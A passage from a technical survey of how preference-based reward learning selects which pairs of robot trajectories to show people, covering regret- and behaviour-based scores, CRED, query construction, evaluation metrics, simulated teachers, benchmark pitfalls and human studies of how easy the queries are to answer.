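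The mobile robot had only 5 to 32 candidate paths, depending on its start and goal. Five error-free answers can identify one path among 32, so a method that learned about paths directly had a very small problem to solve. The two driving results are more informative. The extra features made it harder to learn all the weights, but most of the remaining errors had little effect on the driving.

Choosing pairs by regret also tends to produce easy questions, because the two paths differ in value to the person under at least one plausible reward function. In Driver, simulated users had an average 94% chance of choosing the better path, compared with 84% for pairs chosen by information gain.

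### Counting equivalent reward functions as one

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer decide which differences between reward functions matter. The designer supplies a function $f(R_w, R_{w'})$ that measures how similar two reward functions are in their effects. The program then selects the query with the highest value of

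$$\sum_{q} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\left[P(q \mid w)\,P(q \mid w')\,f(R_w, R_{w'})\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{w}\left[P(q \mid w)\right]}.$$

The sum runs over the possible answers $q$, and $w$ and $w'$ are the parameters of two reward functions drawn independently from the posterior. The product $P(q \mid w)\,P(q \mid w')$ gives more weight to reward functions under which the answer is more likely, and the denominator rescales the result. The score is the expected similarity between two random draws once the person has answered.

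Suppose the reward functions X, Y and Z are equally likely. X and Y lead to the same route, and Z leads to another. Let $f$ be 0 if two functions lead to the same route and −1 if they don't. One query separates X from Y and Z, and another separates Z from X and Y. If people make no mistakes, each gives 0.92 bits of information. But after the query about X, two draws from the posterior still have an average chance of one third of leading to different routes, so the query scores −0.33. The query about Z always identifies the route, so it scores 0.

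Ellis and colleagues tried three versions of $f$:

- **Predicted answers.** Two reward functions are similar if they predict the same answers to a chosen set of comparisons.
- **EPIC distance.** This is an existing measure that ignores changes to a reward function that can't affect which policy is best.
- **Trajectory probabilities.** Each reward function gives every trajectory in a sample a probability that rises with its return. The measure is the distance between the two resulting lists of probabilities.

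They also proved that ordinary information gain is the special case where $f$ is the logarithm of the posterior probability of $w$. Information gain rewards certainty about every parameter, including those that don't affect behaviour.

$f$ can be based on comparisons or trajectories from a different setting than the queries. In one test, a simulated Sawyer robot arm learned where a patient wanted a spoon, but the reward function was meant for a Jaco arm. All three versions beat information gain on all three measures, averaged over 100 runs. In a test with 15 abstract features, the distribution of ten features changed between learning and use, and both applicable versions again beat information gain. A third test used Reddit comments, with queries about veterinary advice and evaluation on philosophy. The largest improvement over information gain across the experiments was 85%.

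In these experiments, the team measured how well the learned reward functions matched the true ones under the different versions of $f$, but didn't train agents and compare their returns. The results therefore show that selecting for a type of similarity improves that similarity, but it is less clear how much behaviour improves. Simulated users gave all the answers. For the Reddit comments, their views on writing quality were random weightings of features such as readability and sentiment.

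### Making a useful pair available

If every candidate shows the robot wandering at random, even the best pair may reveal little about how it should behave.

Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, generate candidates by planning for different reward functions, and they also change the environment in which the robot acts. The environment's parameters, $\theta$, might be the wind in a landing game, the positions of objects on a table or the surfaces of roads. CRED searches for

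$$\max_{\theta}\; \max_{\xi_A, \xi_B}\; F(\xi_A, \xi_B; \theta),$$

where $F$ is the information gain from comparing trajectories $\xi_A$ and $\xi_B$ in environment $\theta$. The search works as follows:

1. Propose an environment.
2. Draw many sets of reward weights from the posterior and keep a few that point in very different directions.
3. Plan the best trajectory for each set in this environment.
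4. Compute the information gain of every pair of these trajectories and record the highest.
5. Use the result to predict which other environments might offer better pairs, and return to step 1.

After a fixed number of rounds, the program shows a person the best pair it has found.

CRED uses ordinary information gain, but ties it to behaviour by planning the candidate trajectories under each reward function. In the delivery example without roadworks, both reward functions lead to route A, so the only candidate pair is route A against itself, which has no information gain. With roadworks, the pair becomes route A against route B and provides 0.16 bits. CRED would therefore use a scenario with imagined roadworks to test whether crossings matter.

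Tung and colleagues ran CRED with ten simulated users on three tasks. The correlation between learned and true rewards reached 0.998 in the landing game, 0.979 in the table task and 0.906 in street navigation. A method that planned only for the average of the posterior levelled off at about 0.6. Removing either the planning for different reward functions or the search over environments made learning slower or less accurate.

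In a study, 25 people each answered six queries per task and method. With CRED, the median correlation was 0.97 on the table task and 0.78 in navigation, compared with 0.75 and 0.57 for random trajectories in random environments. The difference on the table task wasn't statistically significant. Participants also found CRED's pairs easier to compare. The researchers had told them which behaviour to prefer, such as keeping the arm away from electronics, so the study doesn't show how well CRED learns people's own preferences.

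A higher correlation also need not change what the robot does. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* reports tests of an earlier version in which the error in the learned reward was 84% lower than with the best competing method in a grid world and 97% lower on street maps. The resulting policies were only 5 and 1 percentage points more accurate, respectively. Accuracy on the street maps had started at about 90%, so there was little left to gain.

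### Constructing queries

Info-Synth, the method by Nadagouda and colleagues, constructs a pair instead of searching a pool for one. It centres the pair on the estimate of the user's ideal point, so that both answers are equally likely under that estimate. It separates the two options along the direction in which the estimate is most uncertain, so that the answer would be predictable if the user's ideal point were known.

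When people can only compare existing options, Nadagouda and colleagues first construct the ideal pair, then use a distance measure that is quick to compute to find existing pairs close to it. They compute information gain only for those pairs. A pair made by simply replacing each constructed option with its nearest neighbour might differ in the wrong direction. On a synthetic dataset and a dataset of Reddit summaries, their method performed about as well as a full search and took less time.

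They also tuned the controller settings of a simulated wheeled robot, where every constructed setting can be run to produce a trajectory. In other tasks, two points in a space of trajectory features may not correspond to anything the robot can do. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) addressed this problem with a model of realistic trajectories and a penalty for departing from it. Users could find the constructed trajectories incomprehensible if there was no penalty, but a large penalty prevented the method from exploring interesting hypothetical behaviour.

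*Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues, 2026) avoids impossible trajectories by running actual controllers. For each query, the method chooses a starting state far from earlier ones, then runs the latest learned controller and a randomly chosen older one from that state to produce the pair. The task was to bring three masses connected by springs to rest, and a simulated judge preferred whichever trajectory settled faster. From 98 of 200 starting states, the judge preferred the controller learned from 40 comparisons to one trained on 300, so the two were about equally good.

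The figure of 40 doesn't include all the judging. In each round, the team trained two controllers and kept the one with the better worst-case settling time, a choice they acknowledge a person would have to make in practice. They also warn that the method doesn't explore and can get stuck, because each query involves only existing controllers.

The choice of score also matters when queries are constructed. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) constructs queries using a learned model of what different policies lead to. In simulation, reducing the error in predicted preferences to 10% took about 958 random queries, 563 with information gain as the score, and 413 with a score that combines information gain with a preference for difficult distinctions.

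### Features that demonstrations leave open

A robot may learn most of what it needs from demonstrations. Merker and colleagues use comparisons to teach it the rest, such as how much the distance to a bystander matters when the demonstrator neglected it while watching a laptop. Their program identifies neglected features from the variance in the demonstrations and uses a language model to identify irrelevant ones. The more likely a feature is to be irrelevant, the more strongly the program keeps its weight near zero.

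Once the program has discarded the robot's conclusions about the neglected features, nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about those features. The ordinary information gain formula therefore selects pairs that differ in them.

The team also tried keeping the original belief and changing the score to count only information about the neglected features. The robot learned more slowly this way than with the corrected belief. Choosing questions about the right feature doesn't remove the false conclusion that the robot has already drawn about it. The corrected belief helped most when a robot carrying a utensil had learned neither how far to stay from a person nor where to point the utensil. After four queries, that robot's reward was 30.8% higher than with the standard method.

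If the program wrongly classifies a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, the correction deletes what the robot had learned, and people have to teach it again through comparisons. The user study didn't test this risk because the researchers supplied the correct classification.

### The cost of planning

Most scores based on behaviour require finding the best behaviour for many reward functions before any pair can be ranked. In the corridor tests, a run of IDRL took about 40 hours, compared with two to three hours for the other methods. Updating the candidate policies only once cut this to 20 hours for the swimming robot and 10 for the four-legged one. Each further update therefore took at least an hour, and a person would have had to wait that long for the next question. On the larger control tasks, IDRL took about 80 hours and the other methods about 20.

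Planning can also fail. Wilde and colleagues prepared best paths for 200 sets of weights, but their solver sometimes returned poor ones in the driving tasks, so they had to check its results against a list of sampled paths. If a planner misses the best behaviour for a plausible reward function, the program can't show it to people or calculate the regret correctly. The score by Ellis and colleagues avoids this problem when $f$ compares returns on a fixed set of trajectories, because that requires no planning.

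Asking people about what the agent is doing now takes much less computation. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that selection by disagreement often picks behaviour that the current policy rarely produces, so the answers do little for its training. Its proposed method, QPA, draws segments from the agent's recent experience and needs no extra policies. But recent experience may not include the alternatives that a better reward function would favour. If the agent has settled on the wrong route, people would keep comparing small variations of it.

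### A change of environment

Whether two reward functions are equivalent depends on where the agent acts. The delivery robot had no reason to ask about crossings until the roadworks made its route depend on the answer. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that IDRL may not be the best way to learn a reward function for use in other environments, because it aims for a good policy in a single one. They suggest choosing queries for a range of environments instead.

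Wilde and colleagues found that good behaviour in one traffic situation predicted good behaviour in another better than nearly correct weights did. They planned paths in Driver with thousands of inaccurate reward functions, then moved the other car and planned again. The error in the original path had a correlation of 0.92 with the error in the new ones, compared with 0.28 for the error in the weights. With more features, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27.

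Those situations differed only in where the other car started. For the mobile robot, whose features recorded which areas it crossed, neither error predicted anything about trips with a different start and goal, because learning for one trip did not require finding out whether people wanted the robot in areas it never needed to cross.

Ellis and colleagues deal with such changes by basing $f$ on trajectories from the environment where the agent will be used, and CRED can vary the environment during learning. Both methods require someone to specify in advance which environments matter. If nobody can, the case for learning the whole reward function, including the parts that make no difference yet, is stronger.

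## How a ranking of pairs is evaluated

An experiment on query selection can test the ranking of the pairs, the reward model fitted to people's answers, or the policy the agent learns from that reward model. Nearly all studies test the reward model or the policy. These tests give indirect evidence about the ranking, because the reward model also depends on its architecture and the candidate pool, and the policy depends on all of these and on the reinforcement learning algorithm.

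### Testing the ranking itself

A direct test compares the scores with what the answers turn out to be worth:

1. Score a set of candidate pairs before anyone answers.
2. Get an answer for one pair, refit the reward model with that answer added, and measure how much the model improves.
3. Go back to the original reward model and do the same for the next pair.
4. Check whether the pairs with higher scores brought larger improvements.

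The usual measure for step 4 is Spearman's rank correlation. Rank the pairs by score, rank them again by improvement, and let $d$ be the difference between a pair's two ranks. For $n$ pairs without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The result is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. In the invented example below, the improvement is the rise in the reward model's accuracy, in percentage points.

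| Pair | Score (bits) | Rank by score | Improvement | Rank by improvement | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.70 | 1 | 2.0 | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 0.45 | 2 | 3.1 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 0.30 | 3 | 0.4 | 4 | 1 |
| S | 0.12 | 4 | 1.2 | 3 | 1 |
| T | 0.03 | 5 | −0.2 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. With only five pairs, even a correlation this high doesn't show much. Of the 120 possible orders, 8 give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so a score that ordered the pairs at random would do this well about 7% of the time.

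Because the formula uses only ranks, it can compare scores with different units, such as bits and variances. But it gives the order at the bottom of the list as much weight as the order at the top, and people are shown only the top pairs. A program that asks one question here would pick P and gain 2.0 points, which is more than the average of 1.3 for a random pick but well below the 3.1 points that Q would bring. A good test would therefore also include the average improvement from the top few pairs.

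Running the test on 200 candidates takes 200 answers and 200 refits, and the effect of one answer on a neural network can easily be too small to distinguish from the variation between training runs. The test also measures the value of each pair alone, so it misses the redundancy between similar pairs in a batch.

People's opinions of the pairs are easier to collect and can replace the improvements in step 4. After every question, Bıyık and colleagues asked participants to rate the statement "It was easy to choose between the trajectories that the robot showed me" from 1 to 7. They also asked whether participants could tell the two options apart. Each participant answered 30 questions, so the team could have correlated the ratings with the selection scores, but it compared only the averages for the two selection methods. The clarity ratio, a coarser measure, is the share of queries for which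 people state a preference instead of skipping. Mu and colleagues reported it for CLARIFY, along with how often the stated preferences agreed with the true reward.

Direct tests of a ranking are very rare. There seems to be no published study that correlates selection scores for preference pairs with either the improvement from each answer or people's ratings of the pairs. The nearest examples come from other fields:

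- *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) correlates a score for language-model training data with how well a model performs after training on it. It scores whole datasets, which takes one training run per dataset instead of one per example.
- *Evidence Over Plans* (2026) correlates 23 features of trajectories with the gain that student models get from skills extracted from them. It also reports the features that its authors expected to matter but that showed weak or inconsistent correlations.
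- *A new approach to evaluating legibility* (2022) shows people the first part of a robot's motion, records how often they correctly guess its goal, and correlates this with scores that are supposed to predict it.
- *Quantifying Intrinsic Value of Information of Trajectories* (2021) uses Spearman's correlation to check whether measures of a trajectory's value, including one that uses information gain, reflect the properties they should. It calls correlations from 0.4 moderate and from 0.7 strong.

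The study of robot motion comes closest to what query selection needs, because its yardstick is what people can actually see.

### Testing the reward model

**The alignment metric.** When the reward is a weighted sum of features and the true weights $w$ are known, a program can compare directions. Bıyık and colleagues, following Sadigh and colleagues, draw $M = 100$ sets of weights $w_i$ from the posterior and compute

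$$m = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{w\cdot w_i}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert w_i\rVert}.$$

Each term is the cosine of the angle between the true weights and a sample, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction. If the true weights are $(3, 4)$ and the samples are $(4, 3)$, $(0, 5)$ and $(5, 0)$, the cosines are 0.96, 0.8 and 0.6, and their average is 0.79. The mean of the three samples has a cosine of 0.98 with the true weights, so the metric penalises a spread-out posterior even when its mean points in nearly the right direction.

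The metric can't be used with neural networks, whose weights have no such meaning, or with real people, whose true weights nobody knows. It can also be low when the behaviour is already right. For example, the delivery robot's two reward functions, with weights of $(-0.2, 0)$ and $(-1, -3)$ for minutes and crossings, have a cosine of only 0.32, yet both lead to route A. Ellis and colleagues made this objection to learning exact weights, and it applies equally to measuring them.

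A simpler measure is **held-out accuracy**, the share of comparisons kept out of training in which the reward model gives the preferred segment the higher return. It works with any reward model and with labels from real people. Guessing gives 50%, but the highest achievable accuracy may be below 100%. If people choose at random on a quarter of the test pairs, even the true reward function gets only 87.5% on average.

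All methods should be tested on the same pairs. If each method is tested on pairs picked by its own score, one that picks hard pairs looks worse than one that picks easy pairs, even when their reward models are equally good. *Interactive Preference Learning of Utility Functions for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2016) used a shared test set of 10,000 random options, which it ranked with both the true utility function and the learned ones. But if all of a test set comes from clumsy early behaviour, even a large random one doesn't show whether the reward model can judge a competent agent.

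**Calibration.** A reward model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it predicts with 80% confidence turn out as predicted, and likewise at other confidence levels. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of held-out predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size. If a model gets 42 of 60 predictions right at 70% confidence and 30 of 40 right at 95% confidence, the gaps are 0 and 20 percentage points, and the weighted average is 8. The model's overall accuracy of 72% doesn't show that it is overconfident.

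Calibration matters for query selection because programs compute disagreement and information gain from these probabilities.

**The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient.** Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measure how well a reward function's ranking agrees with a person's, without needing a true reward function. For the pairs that the person has compared, they compute

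$$\sigma_{TAC} = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

$P$ is the number of pairs on which the reward function and the person agree, and $Q$ is the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and $Y_0$ is the number that only the person ties. With seven agreements, two disagreements and one pair that only the person ties, the coefficient is $5/\sqrt{9 \times 10}$, or 0.53. Without ties, the coefficient is twice the accuracy minus one, so an accuracy of 80% becomes 0.6.

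The coefficient is more informative when people also compare risky behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, a reward function gives a safe drive 10 points, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. Anyone would rank these three in that order, so the coefficient is 1. A fourth option is a driver who arrives safely 90% of the time and crashes otherwise. The expected return is 4, which ranks this driver above the parked car. A person who would rather leave the car parked disagrees on one of the six pairs, so the coefficient falls to 0.67. Comparisons between single clips can't reveal this error.

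Muslimani and colleagues also prove that the coefficient doesn't change under potential-based shaping, a common way to speed up learning by rewarding the agent for progress and penalizing it for setbacks. The proof assumes that the trajectories start from the same distribution of states and never end. Short clips from the middle of different runs meet neither condition, so a harmless change to the reward function can still change their coefficient.

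Some evidence suggests that the coefficient tracks how well a reward function works. In Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, 11 practitioners tuned reward weights for a simulated moon lander. Agents trained on the results landed on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the coefficient while tuning, and 20% if not.

### Testing the policy

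A more accurate reward model does not always produce a better policy. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, taught simulated aircraft three manoeuvres, using either neural networks or decision trees as reward models. On two of the manoeuvres, the best trees were more accurate than the networks at predicting which trajectory was preferred in each collected pair, but the agents trained with the networks flew better. A reward model that makes few mistakes may still make them in the situations the trained agent ends up in.

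To compare policies across tasks, Lee and colleagues use the normalised return in B-Pref:

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average true return after learning from preferences}}{\text{average true return after learning from the true reward}}.$$

If the agents earn 450 and 600 points, the result is 75%. This can make a method look better than it is, because an agent that acts at random may already earn 300. Measured from 300, the first agent has improved only half as much as the second. Shin and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring a random policy as 0 and a policy trained on the true reward as 100. Bewley and colleagues report the remaining shortfall as a fraction, the "oracle regret ratio", which is 0.5 in this example. Agents sometimes do better with a learned reward than with the true one, perhaps because the learned reward gives more guidance along the way, so normalised returns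 can exceed 100%.

The final return also hides how quickly the agent got there. Suppose two methods start at 0 and reach these normalised returns:

| Queries | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 20% |
| 200 | 75% | 40% |
| 300 | 80% | 60% |
| 400 | 80% | 80% |

Both methods finish at 80%. The average height of the learning curve, which is the area under it divided by the number of queries, is 64% for the first method and 40% for the second. The first is clearly better for someone who can collect only 100 answers. Lee and colleagues plot learning curves but summarise them with returns at the end of training, under several limits on the number of queries.

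With real people, there is no true return to measure. Bıyık and colleagues instead showed participants one trajectory optimised for each learned reward and asked which fitted their preferences better. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), participants rated such trajectories. These tests check whether the trajectories match what participants wanted, but they take more of participants' time and usually cover only one or two trajectories per method.

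### Simulated teachers

Most experiments replace people with a program that knows the true reward. B-Pref has six such teachers, which share one formula:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\beta G_1}}{e^{\beta G_1}+e^{\beta G_2}}, \qquad G_i = \sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\, r_t^i,$$

where $r_t^i$ is the true reward at step $t$ of segment $i$ and $H$ is the segment's length. The rationality constant $\beta$ sets how reliably the teacher picks the higher return. If $\gamma$ is below 1, early steps count for less. Two more settings are the probability $\epsilon$ of reversing an answer and a threshold for skipping a query or calling a tie. Each flawed teacher departs from the perfect one in a single respect.

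The table shows how the teachers respond to three pairs of walking clips when an average segment has a return of 20. It also includes the teachers that Mu and colleagues built for S-EPOA and CLARIFY.

| Teacher | Setting | Striding (30) or fallen (5) | Two good gaits (30 or 29) | Two falls (1.5 or 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | $\beta \to \infty$ | First | First | First |
| Noisy | $\beta = 1$ | First | First, 73% of the time | First, 79% of the time |
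| Mistaken | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | First, 90% of the time | First, 90% of the time | First, 90% of the time |
| Skipping | Threshold of 2 | First | First | Skips |
| Equal | Threshold of 2 | First | Tie | Tie |
| Short-sighted | $\gamma = 0.9$ | Depends on the final steps | Depends on the final steps | Depends on the final steps |
| S-EPOA | 30% of a full trajectory's return | First | Guesses | Guesses |
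| CLARIFY | 50% of a segment's return | First | Skips | Skips |

(For S-EPOA, the table assumes that the full trajectories compare in the same way as the clips.)

B-Pref's thresholds are 10% of the average return of a segment under the current policy, so they rise as the agent improves. The short-sighted teacher puts 65% of the weight on the last ten steps of a 50-step segment.

None of the B-Pref teachers fails quite as people probably do. The mistaken teacher prefers a fallen robot to a striding one as often as it picks the worse of two good gaits. The skipping teacher declines to compare two bad clips, however different they are, but answers correctly for two good ones that are nearly the same. The noisy teacher is more realistic because it makes more errors on close pairs, but its error rate depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying all rewards by ten makes it pick the better of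 the two good gaits almost every time, although the clips look the same.

Mu and colleagues' teachers for S-EPOA and CLARIFY answer perfectly except on close pairs, where the S-EPOA teacher guesses and the CLARIFY teacher skips. In small labelling tests for both methods, people also made more errors when returns were close. But the S-EPOA teacher uses the returns of the full trajectories, not of the clips. If one robot falls early in its run and another falls late, their total returns may be similar, and the teacher guesses even when one clip shows walking and the other a fall. It also answers perfectly on two nearly identical clips if the rest of the two runs differed enough. Both teachers use only returns and ignore how the clips look.

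### How benchmarks mislead

Which selection score performs best can depend on the simulated teacher, for instance when the teacher follows the choice model that the score assumes, as in the tests of information gain. A perfect teacher gives an advantage to scores that select near-ties, because it answers them correctly and so provides information that no person could. A convincing test would use several teachers, including some that make errors none of the competing scores was designed to handle. Performance on the task also has to be sensitive to the teacher's errors. In the aircraft experiments, the teacher could get about 20% of its answers wrong before performance dropped much, so a method that reduced errors from 10% to 5% would have improved performance little.

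Some tasks, including many of those on which Shin and colleagues compared ensembles with dropout, barely depend on the reward at all. The team measured this dependence for tasks in D4RL, a widely used collection of recordings, as

$$\text{degradation} = \frac{\max(T - B,\, 0)}{T - W} \times 100\%,$$

where $T$ is the return with the true reward, and $B$ and $W$ are the best and worst of the returns with zero reward, with constant reward and from a random policy. In a medium-sized maze, $T$ was 134.6, $B$ was 44.8 and $W$ was 30.5, which gives 86%. For a running cheetah with recordings of medium quality, the degradation was only 2.5%. The algorithms stay close to the recorded behaviour, so when the recordings are good, the agent does well whatever the reward. Shin and colleagues recommended only tasks with a degradation of at least 20%, and one of their five, a cheetah with random recordings,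 only just reached that.

Their results for a cheetah with expert recordings show the danger. On a scale where the true reward scores 100, agents scored 176 with pairs chosen by disagreement and 104 with random pairs. But a constant reward also did better than the true one on this task, so we can learn almost nothing from the gap about the quality of the pairs.

Such gaps can also be due to chance, because each of those scores averages only three runs. Mu and colleagues used five runs per method for S-EPOA and six for CLARIFY, and Lee and colleagues used ten. CLARIFY's success rate on the box-closing task had a standard deviation of 16 percentage points across runs. If two methods both vary that much and have six runs each, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 9 points, so even a 15-point difference could easily be due to chance. Reducing the standard error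 to 2.5 points would take 82 runs per method. Lee and colleagues discard the best and worst quarters of their runs before averaging, which reduces the influence of outliers, and they report confidence intervals.

A ranking can also look good because the random baseline is poor. A fair comparison draws random pairs from the same candidate pool and uses the same reward model and training, so that only the ranking differs. The Mountain Car experiment by Wilson and colleagues didn't do this. Some comparisons have no random baseline. S-EPOA's main competitors, PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, all chose pairs by disagreement, so beating them doesn't show that S-EPOA beats random choice. A sensible baseline also needn't be uniformly random. Bewley and colleagues compared each new trajectory with randomly chosen earlier ones, which guarantees that people see all new behaviour and doesn't require scoring the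 pairs.

Finally, most studies count queries, although people's time is the scarce resource. If ranked pairs take six seconds each and random pairs take four, 100 ranked queries take as long as 150 random ones, so a ranking that saves a third of the queries saves no time. Skipped queries take time too. If people skip half of a method's queries and a study counts only the answers, the method looks twice as efficient as it is. People may also have to wait while the program retrains and scores the next candidates. In Zhou and Biyik's tests, this took an ensemble about a minute per query, many times longer than a person needs to answer.

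The time people take to compare a pair isn't hard to measure. *Active Learning of Ordinal Embeddings* (2022), in which people compared football trajectories, recorded response times and fatigue as well as accuracy.

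## Do people find the top-ranked pairs reasonable to compare?

People can object to a pair of clips for several reasons. They may see no difference, or only one that has nothing to do with the task. They may care about the difference but be unable to say which clip is better. Or they may find the choice easy but not see why the robot is asking. The table lists four requirements based on these objections.

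| Requirement | A pair that fails it | How researchers can check |
|---|---|---|
| The clips differ visibly | Two strides in which one knee bends slightly further | Ask people whether they can tell the clips apart |
| The difference bears on the task | The same walk from two starting positions | Ask people which details they considered |
| People can state a preference with confidence | One robot lurches forward and falls, another stands still | Collect ease ratings, count skipped queries, repeat some queries, or compare answers with a known reward |
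| The question makes sense to the person | Two new ways of falling over, after fifty answers in favour of walking upright | Ask people what they think the robot has learned |

Most studies with human participants measure confidence. They compare the favourite pairs of two or three selection methods, usually on a few tasks.

### Ease ratings for information gain

Bıyık and colleagues had people rate every question they answered. Fifteen participants taught the simulated car and the capsule-throwing robot, and 12 taught a Fetch robot arm. In each experiment, participants answered 30 questions each in random order, 15 chosen by information gain and 15 by volume removal, without knowing which score was used to choose each question. There was no "About Equal" option, so they had to pick a trajectory even if the two looked the same.

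Participants found the questions chosen by information gain easier than those chosen by volume removal on all three robots (p < 0.005). Volume removal also produced several pairs that participants couldn't tell apart, which information gain largely avoided. This difference was statistically significant for the car and the capsule-throwing robot. For these two robots, participants also preferred the final trajectory learned through information gain (p < 0.05).

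Information gain did better than volume removal on both visible difference and confidence. But volume removal is a weak baseline because it favors pairs of identical trajectories. The participants never saw random pairs, and they might have found those nearly as easy as information gain's, since simulated users made only slightly more mistakes on them. The study is therefore good evidence that volume removal picks bad questions, but much weaker evidence that information gain picks unusually good ones.

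The researchers also made the comparisons easier. Before the first question, participants ranked plain-language descriptions of the task's features, which gave them criteria to apply. For the Fetch arm, the researchers dropped the average-speed feature and had the arm move directly to its final position. People who see two complicated movements without first ranking the features may find the same kind of pair much harder to compare.

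### Human labels on near-ties

In their work on S-EPOA, Mu and colleagues tested whether people make more mistakes when two segments have similar returns. Labellers watched pairs of 1.5-second clips and chose the one that better followed a written instruction, such as to run as fast as possible. They labelled 60 pairs for each size of difference in return. Their choices agreed with the true returns less often as the difference got smaller. With 60 answers, an agreement rate of 75% has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points, so the downward trend is more reliable than any single rate.

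Mu and colleagues ran a similar test for CLARIFY and let people skip queries. They used gaps of 10, 100 and 300 points for a robot arm turning a dial or hammering a nail, and gaps of 1, 10 and 30 for Walker. With larger gaps, people skipped fewer queries and answered more accurately.

Both tests varied the difference in return between clips but didn't control how similar the clips looked. They confirm that people struggle to compare clips with nearly equal returns, but they don't show whether this is because the clips looked alike or because they looked different but were about equally good.

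Mu and colleagues also compared S-EPOA's selection rule with three other methods, using 60 human labels per method. Labels for S-EPOA's queries agreed with the true reward more often. They conclude that people found these queries easier to distinguish, but nobody asked the labellers whether they did. Agreement with the reward measures whether answers are correct, and people can answer correctly on a pair they found difficult.

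CLARIFY reports the most detailed human results, from a test on Walker. The test compared its method with that of Shin and colleagues, which selects queries by ensemble disagreement. Each method had three runs, each with 100 human answers collected in batches of 20. The last three rows of the table follow from the first two.

| Walker, human labellers | Disagreement | CLARIFY |
|---|---|---|
| Queries on which people stated a preference | 53% | 63% |
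| Stated preferences that matched the true reward | 67% | 87% |
| Correct answers per 100 queries | 36 | 55 |
| Wrong answers per 100 queries | 18 | 8 |
| Skipped queries per 100 | 47 | 37 |

The agents trained on these answers reached an average return of 266 with disagreement and 421 with CLARIFY.

With only three runs per method, the ten-point difference in clarity has a standard error of about 6 points, so it could be due to chance. The 20-point difference in accuracy is more convincing, since its standard error is also about 6 points. There is therefore stronger evidence that CLARIFY helped people answer correctly than that it helped them answer more often.

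The papers' authors did the labelling in both projects. They knew the tasks well and are probably better than most people at spotting a small difference in gait, so every method would probably do worse with ordinary users. They also had a stake in the outcome, and neither paper mentions hiding from them which method had chosen a query.

Some of the answers counted as wrong under the true reward may have followed the labelling instructions correctly. Labellers for Walker were told to choose the more stable robot, to consider speed and smoothness only if stability was equal, and to consider posture last. The true reward combines such qualities into one number. If one robot is slightly steadier and the other walks much faster, a labeller who follows the instructions picks the steadier robot, but the faster one may have the higher return.

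### Clarity with a simulated teacher

Mu and colleagues also measured clarity with their simulated teacher, which skips near-ties. The table shows the share of queries the teacher could answer at the 50% threshold. MR and PT are two other preference-learning methods, whose reward models are a standard neural network and a transformer, respectively.

| Task | Disagreement | MR | PT | CLARIFY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
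| Turn a dial | 32% | 47% | 44% | 76% |
| Hammer | 13% | 50% | 49% | 63% |
| Sweep into a hole | 26% | 37% | 32% | 69% |
| Walker, walking | 16% | 36% | 38% | 47% |

The disagreement method comes last on every task. How to interpret this depends on how MR and PT chose their queries, but the paper gives a selection rule only for the disagreement method. MR and PT seem to have chosen at random, since their figures are within about 5 points of each other on every task, as one would expect if both drew random pairs from the same recordings. If so, the disagreement method favors near-ties. On the hammering task, about one in eight of its pairs had clearly different returns, compared with one in two random pairs.

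This supports the narrower objection that disagreement favours pairs of nearly equal value. It can't show that the clips looked alike, because the simulated teacher receives only returns.

S-EPOA's own rule only partly solves the problem. With its simulated teacher, the share of distinguishable queries rose from 33% to 48% for a running cheetah and from 24% to 46% for a running Walker. On two tasks with a four-legged robot, the share rose by only 2 points on one and 3 on the other. Even with S-EPOA, the teacher had to guess on more than half of the queries in every task.

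People stated a preference much more often than the simulated teacher did. On Walker, people answered 53% of the queries chosen by disagreement, while the teacher answered 16%. For CLARIFY's queries, the figures were 63% for people and 47% for the teacher. CLARIFY's advantage in clarity shrank from 31 percentage points with the teacher to 10 with people.

People's accuracy suggests that they often guessed, though they may have seen differences that the teacher's threshold ignored. Suppose they were right on every pair that the teacher could have judged and guessed at random on the other pairs they answered. For disagreement, they would then be right on 16 queries out of 100 plus half of the other 37 or 38, or about 65% of their answers. The same calculation gives 87% for CLARIFY. The observed accuracies were 67% for disagreement and 87% for CLARIFY.

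The close match may be luck, since the runs were small and each run's queries depended on earlier answers. Still, a clarity ratio based on people's answers probably measures their willingness to guess as well as their ability to judge. A high ratio is weak evidence that people can judge the pairs unless their answers are also accurate.

### Questions that give the wrong impression

A pair can meet the first three requirements and still puzzle the person. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot that is learning to put away dishes. It already knows where to stack them but not how high above the table to carry them. The most informative question shows one trajectory that stays low and stacks the dishes, and another that stays high and therefore never stacks them. Someone who wants the dishes carried low can choose easily, but will also conclude that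 the robot hasn't understood stacking.

Habibian and colleagues argue that people often find such questions arbitrary and misleading. Their remedy is to model what a person will infer from a question. They summarise what the robot has learned as

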